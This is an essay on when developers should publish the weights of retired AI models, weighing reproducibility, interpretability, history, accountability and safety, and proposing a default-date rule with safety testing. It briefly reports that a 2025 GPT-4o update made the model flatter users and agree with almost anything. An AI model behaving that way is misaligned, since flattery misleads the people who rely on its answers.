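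An old flagship model may therefore stay unpublished even when its developer has little reason to keep it secret, because the company would gain so little from publishing it. Someone would have to check the licences for the training data, test the model for dangerous abilities and prepare the files, all for a product that no longer earns money. Altman's answer about GPT-4 fits this explanation better than it fits a fear of competitors or criminals.

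The few cases also suggest how reliable promises of later release are. Baidu named an exact day for a model it was about to launch, when it badly needed developers' attention, and kept to it. Musk gave an approximate date for a model that xAI had already replaced, and by that date the company had newer products to promote.

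## The case for eventual disclosure

A developer gains little by publishing an old model, but other people may gain a lot. Scientists want to repeat experiments on it and study how it worked. Historians want a record of it, critics want to check what the company said about it, and some customers want to keep using it, though not all of these people need the weights.

### Repeating experiments

In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would stop supporting Codex, its model for writing code. According to *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, a commentary from the same week, 96 papers had mentioned Codex in their abstracts. One team was halfway through a study of beginners programming with it, as *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) recounts. After complaints, OpenAI let approved researchers keep using the model and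 postponed the final shutdown until early 2024.

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, later tried to repeat published experiments that used OpenAI's models. One of these, by Ahmed and colleagues, tested whether a model summarises computer code better if it first receives extra facts about the code. Most of the study, including the test of how much each kind of fact helped, used a Codex model that is no longer available, so nobody can repeat that part. A smaller part used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was still available, and Angermeir and colleagues ran this part 30 times. The extra facts still helped slightly with Java code, but they now made the summaries worse for two other programming languages. Ahmed's team had not recorded which version of GPT-3.5 Turbo it used, so outsiders can't tell whether the original finding was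 wrong or the model had changed.

This problem is common in medicine. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most used models in the abstracts of biomedical papers from 2022 to early 2026. In 42% of them, the developer had retired the model before the paper came out or would retire it within two years. A third of the papers about Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after its retirement. The share is now higher, because the researchers counted GPT-4o, the second most used model, as having no retirement date, and OpenAI has since set one. They also used GPT-4o to pick the model names out of the abstracts, so it may soon be impossible to repeat their study exactly.

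But missing code and data also often make studies hard to repeat. Of the 85 software papers Angermeir and colleagues examined, 35 came with no code or data, and another 15 with too little to use. They found 18 that looked repeatable and used OpenAI's models. Withdrawn models hindered attempts to repeat at least four of these, and missing files hindered six. Releasing old weights would not have supplied the missing files, but a paper's authors can do that themselves, while only OpenAI could bring back Codex.

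A stronger objection is that newer open models serve research just as well, and often they do. *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) tested open models on a task for which the same researchers had used a Codex model before OpenAI discontinued it. Anyone who wants to know whether language models can reproduce software bugs is better off with a current open model than with Codex.

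For some questions, an old flagship's weights would be a poor choice even if they were available. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) used only a handful of chips to train a small model that ranks search results, and published the data, code and settings for every step. A researcher who wants to know how training data affects behaviour can change the data and retrain such a model, which they could not do if they had a flagship's weights but not its data.

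Another model cannot serve as a substitute when the research is about one particular model. If a hospital tested GPT-4 on its patients' records and someone doubts the result, testing a newer model cannot settle the matter. The original model is also needed when researchers have used a closed model to grade other models' answers, which Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, describes as increasingly popular. Once that model is unavailable, nobody can grade a new model on the same scale.

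Open weights also protect researchers when a hosting company withdraws a model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study of 15 hosted models, ten of which the hosting service removed in June and July 2026. Google published the weights of one of them, Gemma 3 12B, so the paper is too pessimistic in treating it as impossible for anyone to re-examine. Another team can download the weights and run the tests again, though perhaps not with exactly the same software settings. That would not be possible with a closed model.

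### Studying the internals

The best scientific reason to release a model's weights is that researchers need them to study its activations. According to Michaelov and colleagues, a closed model is good enough to show that a task is possible, or to produce an answer that people can check, such as a mathematical proof. Researchers could in principle also use one for fair tests and comparisons if the company kept fixed versions available, but they can't use it to study internal mechanisms. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 that has let users see the probability of any token they choose. OpenAI has retired GPT-3, so in this respect researchers now have less access to closed models than they had in 2020.

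Claude 3 Sonnet would be a good candidate for release. Anthropic's researchers published a map of concepts inside it in 2024, and the company retired the model the following year. Outsiders still cannot check the map or try a better method on the same model.

Michaelov and colleagues argue that anyone studying AI's effects on people should generally use the systems people use. Hundreds of millions of people have talked to ChatGPT. If a psychologist in 2030 wants to know why GPT-4o agreed with its users so readily, an open model that few of them ever used will be of limited help. Researchers can still use open models such as Llama or Qwen to study the many features of neural networks that are probably common to all large models.

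### A record for historians

*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) presents a collection of machine-written English and Czech texts for linguists to compare with human writing. The texts come mainly from closed models, because researchers can archive open models whole and generate text from them later. The collection came too late to include the original GPT-3 of 2020, which the paper describes as "probably lost forever". vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost* points out that the model that launched ChatGPT in 2022 is also unavailable to the public.

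The essay on vale.rocks argues that people will later notice new characteristics in AI models and want to look for them in old ones. Historians usually work with written records, and ChatGPT has left more than most technologies have, in papers, news reports and millions of saved conversations. But these records contain only answers to questions that people thought of asking at the time. Even a large collection of GPT-3's stories can't show how it would have answered a different question.

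This argument supports preservation more strongly than prompt release. A historian can wait 20 years for a model if somebody has kept it. "Lost forever" may also be too strong for GPT-3, since OpenAI may still have the weights. A librarian writing for Inside Higher Ed recommends established archive practices for AI, such as keeping copies in several places and checking the files for damage. These practices work while the weights are still secret.

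### Checking past claims

In July 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 was getting worse, and an OpenAI vice president publicly denied it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou then published the prime number test mentioned earlier, in which scores changed dramatically between March and June. The test did not show that GPT-4 had become less capable, although it looked like proof that the users were right. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, noticed that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", but neither was really checking the number. Such a change in behavior can still break a customer's software.

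Outsiders could resolve this because both versions were still online. OpenAI later scheduled GPT-4 to be withdrawn on October 23, 2026. Anyone revisiting the argument now would have to rely on the published answers.

The example also shows the limits of the argument, since hosted access was enough without the weights. Weights alone can mislead an investigator unless the company also publishes the system prompt and filters. But with hosted access, the company decides who can use the model, and it has no reason to welcome a journalist looking for old faults. Accountability therefore requires an outside body to control access to the model, whether or not the weights are public.

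### Customers who want to keep a model

When OpenAI withdrew Codex, it advised programmers to switch to GPT-3.5, which performed worse in some settings. A reader's comment under *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* describes another problem with withdrawing models. Companies use language models to turn documents into lists of numbers so that software can find documents with similar meanings. Software cannot compare lists from different models, so a company that has to change models must process its whole archive again, even if the old model was good enough.

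A customer who had the weights could keep using the same version of a model. Solaiman and colleagues list this stable access among the benefits of running a model on one's own hardware. Longer paid access would also help, but the customer would still depend on the developer's next decision.

The main objection to releasing old models' weights to preserve continuity is that some of these models have faults that only their developer can correct for everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users and agree with almost anything. If people had been running their own copies, many would have kept the faulty version, and some would have preferred it. Keeping a faulty version matters less for a business that uses a model to sort invoices than for a lonely person who treats one as a friend. Many users who protested when GPT-4o disappeared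 from ChatGPT were attached to it in that way. They could not run such a large model at home, so they would depend on whichever hosting firm offered it, and that firm might take less care than OpenAI. The continuity argument is therefore good for business software but doubtful for companions.

### Size, weakness and staff time

Altman objected to releasing GPT-4 because it is big and not very good. Its weakness does not matter to researchers who want to study GPT-4 itself, and they could rent the chips it needs instead of buying them for $575,000, an estimate based on the leaked figures. Three servers with eight chips each would hold the model. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier for gpt-oss, renting them would cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day. Most university departments could afford to repeat one experiment at that price, and several could share the cost.

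Mowshowitz supports preservation but agrees that keeping every old model on sale would cost too much to be practical. In *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, Johnson and Obradovich (2024) seek a compromise between developers' interest in restricting outdated models and researchers' needs. As summarised in an essay on vale.rocks, they suggest that companies could restart an old model on request and charge the people who want it, or that a public or private third party could host many old models together. According to the essay, too few people would probably pay, and a fee might keep history for those with money. The essay's preferred option is open weights, though by its own account companies have no real incentive to publish them and might help their rivals by doing so if newer models still contain the same "special sauce".

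Preparing a release also takes staff time. Suppose, using invented figures, that six people work on it for three months at $400,000 each per year, and the safety tests use $1 million of computing. The total is $1.6 million, less than 2% of the $100 million or more that GPT-4 cost to develop. The larger drawback is that these people would otherwise be working on the next model. A company can reduce the staff time needed by preparing the files at launch, while the people who built the model still remember where everything is. It would still have to run the safety tests just before release, using current tools.

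### Which purposes need weights

| Purpose | Least disclosure that would serve it | What public weights would add |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a test of the model's answers | Hosted access to the exact version | Independence from the developer |
| Study activations | Experiments run on the developer's computers | Freedom to try any method |
| Check claims about cost or energy use | Training computation and energy figures | Very little |
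| Find out whether the model saw test questions in training | A searchable record of the training data | Indirect evidence from memorised text |
| Write a history of how the technology developed | Size, architecture, training computation and an outline of the recipe | A chance to ask the model new questions |
| Keep software working | Longer paid access | A copy that nobody can withdraw |

Two of the six purposes require only facts about the model. A company could publish a retired model's size, a description of its architecture and the amount of computation used to train it with little extra work, because European law already requires it to document them for regulators. Safety is a poor reason to withhold these facts, and competition is a weak one once the company's current models use a different design.

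Controlled access would be enough for three of the others if people could trust the developer to keep providing it, and a search tool would be enough for the training data. The case for publishing weights therefore depends heavily on how much one trusts a company to keep serving people who no longer bring it income, and the history of Codex gives little reason for that trust.

### Delayed release of software

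Software companies have experimented with delayed disclosure for decades. *Delayed Open Source Publication* (Schoen, Vasile and Fogel, 2024) surveys cases in which a company sold software under a restrictive licence and planned from the start to make it open source later. Some companies set a date, while others waited for an event, such as the launch of the next version, or a condition, such as enough funding. Schoen and colleagues note that conditional promises do not always lead to a release.

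The best-known scheme that sets a date for lifting restrictions is the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced in 2016. It lets other companies read and change the code but restricts commercial use. Under MariaDB's *Business Source License 1.1* (2017), each version of a program switches to an open-source licence on a date the company chooses or four years after publication, whichever comes first. HashiCorp, which makes software for managing cloud computing, adopted the licence for almost all its products in 2023. Several companies chose it to stop competitors from selling their software as a hosted service, and AI developers have a similar fear.

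The comparison fails because the source code is public from the first day, as MariaDB explains. Thousands of people already have copies when the four years end, and only their legal rights to use them change. The company does not have to do anything, so it cannot miss the date. With secret weights, the company has to release something nobody else has. An escrow agent who already held a copy would remove this difference. The licence would also suit weights that are public but restricted. If xAI had used such a clause for Grok 2.5, the ban on training other models would end automatically by August 2029.

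Qt, a toolkit for building program windows and buttons, is a more useful precedent. The volunteers who used it to build the KDE desktop worried about depending on one company. They obtained a contract that let a foundation publish Qt under an open licence if the company stopped developing it for more than a year. The foundation never had to do so, but the volunteers had an enforceable right, while people waiting for Grok 3 had only Musk's promise to release it by a date that he then missed.

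### Old game code

id Software, the company behind Doom and Quake, published the program code of its old games for many years. Doom came out in December 1993 and its code in December 1997. Quake's code followed three and a half years after the game, and that of Quake III Arena after more than five. By then, id was selling newer technology to other studios. Fans adapted the games to new computers, which is why people can still play them on almost anything with a screen.

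But id gave away only the code of its games. It kept its rights to the levels, artwork and sound, so players still needed to own the game, and the free code may even have helped sales. A model's weights cannot be divided this way because they are both the program and the content. Third-party material is also harder to remove from a model. When id published Doom's code, it left out a sound library that belonged to another company, and programmers wrote a replacement. If an AI developer trains a model on a newspaper archive under a licence that forbids publication, it cannot cut the archive out of the finished weights.

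The releases also depended on id's lead programmer, John Carmack, who believed in sharing code and persuaded the company to do it. The company had no rule that would have kept the releases going after he left.

### Declassification

Governments face a problem closer to that of AI developers, since some of their old secrets are still dangerous. British law requires departments to transfer records to an archive after 20 years (Canning and Jaillant, 2025, *AI to review government records*). Officials have to review the records first, which is a huge job now that most are digital. In the United States, a 2009 executive order makes classified records of historical value public automatically after 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption, for example because the information would help somebody build weapons of mass destruction. A separate law covers the design of nuclear weapons and sets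 no date for automatic release.

AI developers could copy the way this system assigns the burden of proof. Secrecy ends unless an agency asks for more time and gives a reason from a fixed list, and a panel drawn from several agencies can overrule the agency.

But an official can black out one paragraph of a file and release the rest, which nobody can do reliably with a model's weights. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that such methods tend to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. In some cases, further training on as few as ten unrelated examples brought it back. A developer therefore has to release all of a model's knowledge or none of it. A 25-year wait is also too long. By then, a language model will interest only historians, and the scientists who wanted to check a result will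 have retired.

Declassification is a better guide for documents, such as the redacted passages in safety reports. Reviewers can go through those line by line.

### Proposals for tiered release

Several groups have proposed ways to release models that fall between secrecy and full publication. In *Beyond the Binary*, Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, argue that a developer should open a model only as far as it can demonstrate safety. Under their proposal, most models could be fully open. For a riskier model with clear scientific value, researchers could apply to download the weights, much as medical researchers apply for data from UK Biobank. Others could experiment in a "sandbox", a closed environment from which they cannot copy the weights.

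If approved researchers can download a model, it can leak, as Meta's first LLaMA model did. A sandbox is safer for any model whose public release would be a serious problem.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from Concordia AI and Z.AI, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may publish the weights of green models, restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and hold back red ones until a new evaluation. Z.AI staged the release of its own GLM-5.3, first letting selected security partners test the model, then selling hosted access, and finally publishing the weights. Z.AI makes its money from open-weight models, so it has an interest in a framework that permits them, but this one also allows for withholding a model's weights.

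This framework also judges a model's danger against society's defences, so a model could move from red to green as those improved.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a stricter, three-tier system that would never release the weights of top-tier models. Any rule of this kind needs to specify whether the top tier covers the best current models or those above a fixed level of danger, because only the first definition lets every model leave the tier as it ages.

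An interviewee quoted in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed releasing a model in stages, starting with research papers and the architecture, then hosted access, and finally the weights once people understood the model's safety better. *GPT-SW3* (2023) describes a similar process for the Nordic language model of that name. Its developers first gave the weights to Nordic researchers whose applications they had checked by hand, collected reports of flaws, and then published the weights for everyone. It helped that the model was far from the most powerful of its time. For a retired commercial model that has already had years of hosted use, the natural order would be to release facts about the model first, then give researchers access, then release the weights.

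### Three ways to write a rule

A rule could require disclosure on a fixed date, such as four years after launch. Everyone could plan for it, as they can with the expiry of a patent. But the date could arrive when the model is dangerous or its design is still in use.

A rule could instead require companies to release a model's weights when they retire it. This would suit customers best, because they would get the weights just as the hosted service ended. But a company could easily evade the rule by keeping an old model nominally on sale at an absurd price, or by selling it to a single customer. A company might also leave a faulty model running because retiring it would mean publishing it.

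Under the third design, the developer publishes the weights on a default date unless the model fails a safety test or the developer wins an extension. This is the best of the three designs because it is the only one that can stop a dangerous release.

The rule would have to treat the two reasons for secrecy, competition and safety, differently. If a developer cites competition, it should have to prove that secrecy is still needed, and publication should go ahead if it does not. For safety, the weights should stay private until the model has passed a safety test. Because a company could keep its model secret by never testing it, an outside body should run the test, and the developer should set aside the money for it at launch.

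*Beyond the Binary* suggests that government institutes such as Britain's AISI should develop the risk thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. These institutes are suited to judging danger but have less experience with trade secrets, so an independent arbitrator could hear the commercial claims. The developer should not decide either question alone, because it bears most of the downsides of release and gets few of the benefits.

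A developer could justify an extension on commercial or legal grounds if it still sells a model built on the same base, if a data licence forbids publication, or if a court case depends on the model. Neither embarrassment nor a general reference to "the competitive landscape" should be enough. Each extension should last at most a year, and the developer should have to publish its reason. Safety concerns should not justify an extension for the model's size or training computation.

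The rule also needs a clear starting date. Commey recommends recording separately when a developer announces a model, when it offers hosted access, when it publishes the weights, and when different groups can actually run the model. The start of hosted access is the best choice because customers and researchers begin to depend on the model then. Each version should have its own date, as it does under the Business Source License.

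Suppose a company launches a model called Heron and, ten months later, a better model built on the same base. It retires Heron in month 26 and the successor in month 44. The fixed-date rule requires publication after 48 months. The default rule sets 36 months, but requires the company to publish Heron's size, architecture and training computation when it retires Heron.

| Rule | Weights published if Heron is harmless | Customers' wait after retirement | Rivals' access to a base still in use | Result if Heron could help make a biological weapon |
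|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Month 48 | 22 months | None | Everyone gets the weights |
| Retirement trigger | Month 26 | None | 18 months | Everyone gets the weights |
| Default date with safety test | Month 44, after an eight-month extension | 18 months | None | Weights stay private, with a new test each year |

The default rule is not the best option on every criterion. Customers wait a year and a half for the weights, and most will have moved to another model by then. The company could sell them access until the weights came out, or run Heron for researchers a few days each month. If Heron is harmless and shares nothing with a current product, the retirement trigger gives a better result, and the company could choose to publish early.

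If Heron fails the test, scientists can still run experiments on the developer's computers and historians can still read the facts published in month 26, but customers get nothing more. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel accept that some models may never be safe to open at any level. Such a model could fail the yearly test for as long as anyone keeps its weights.
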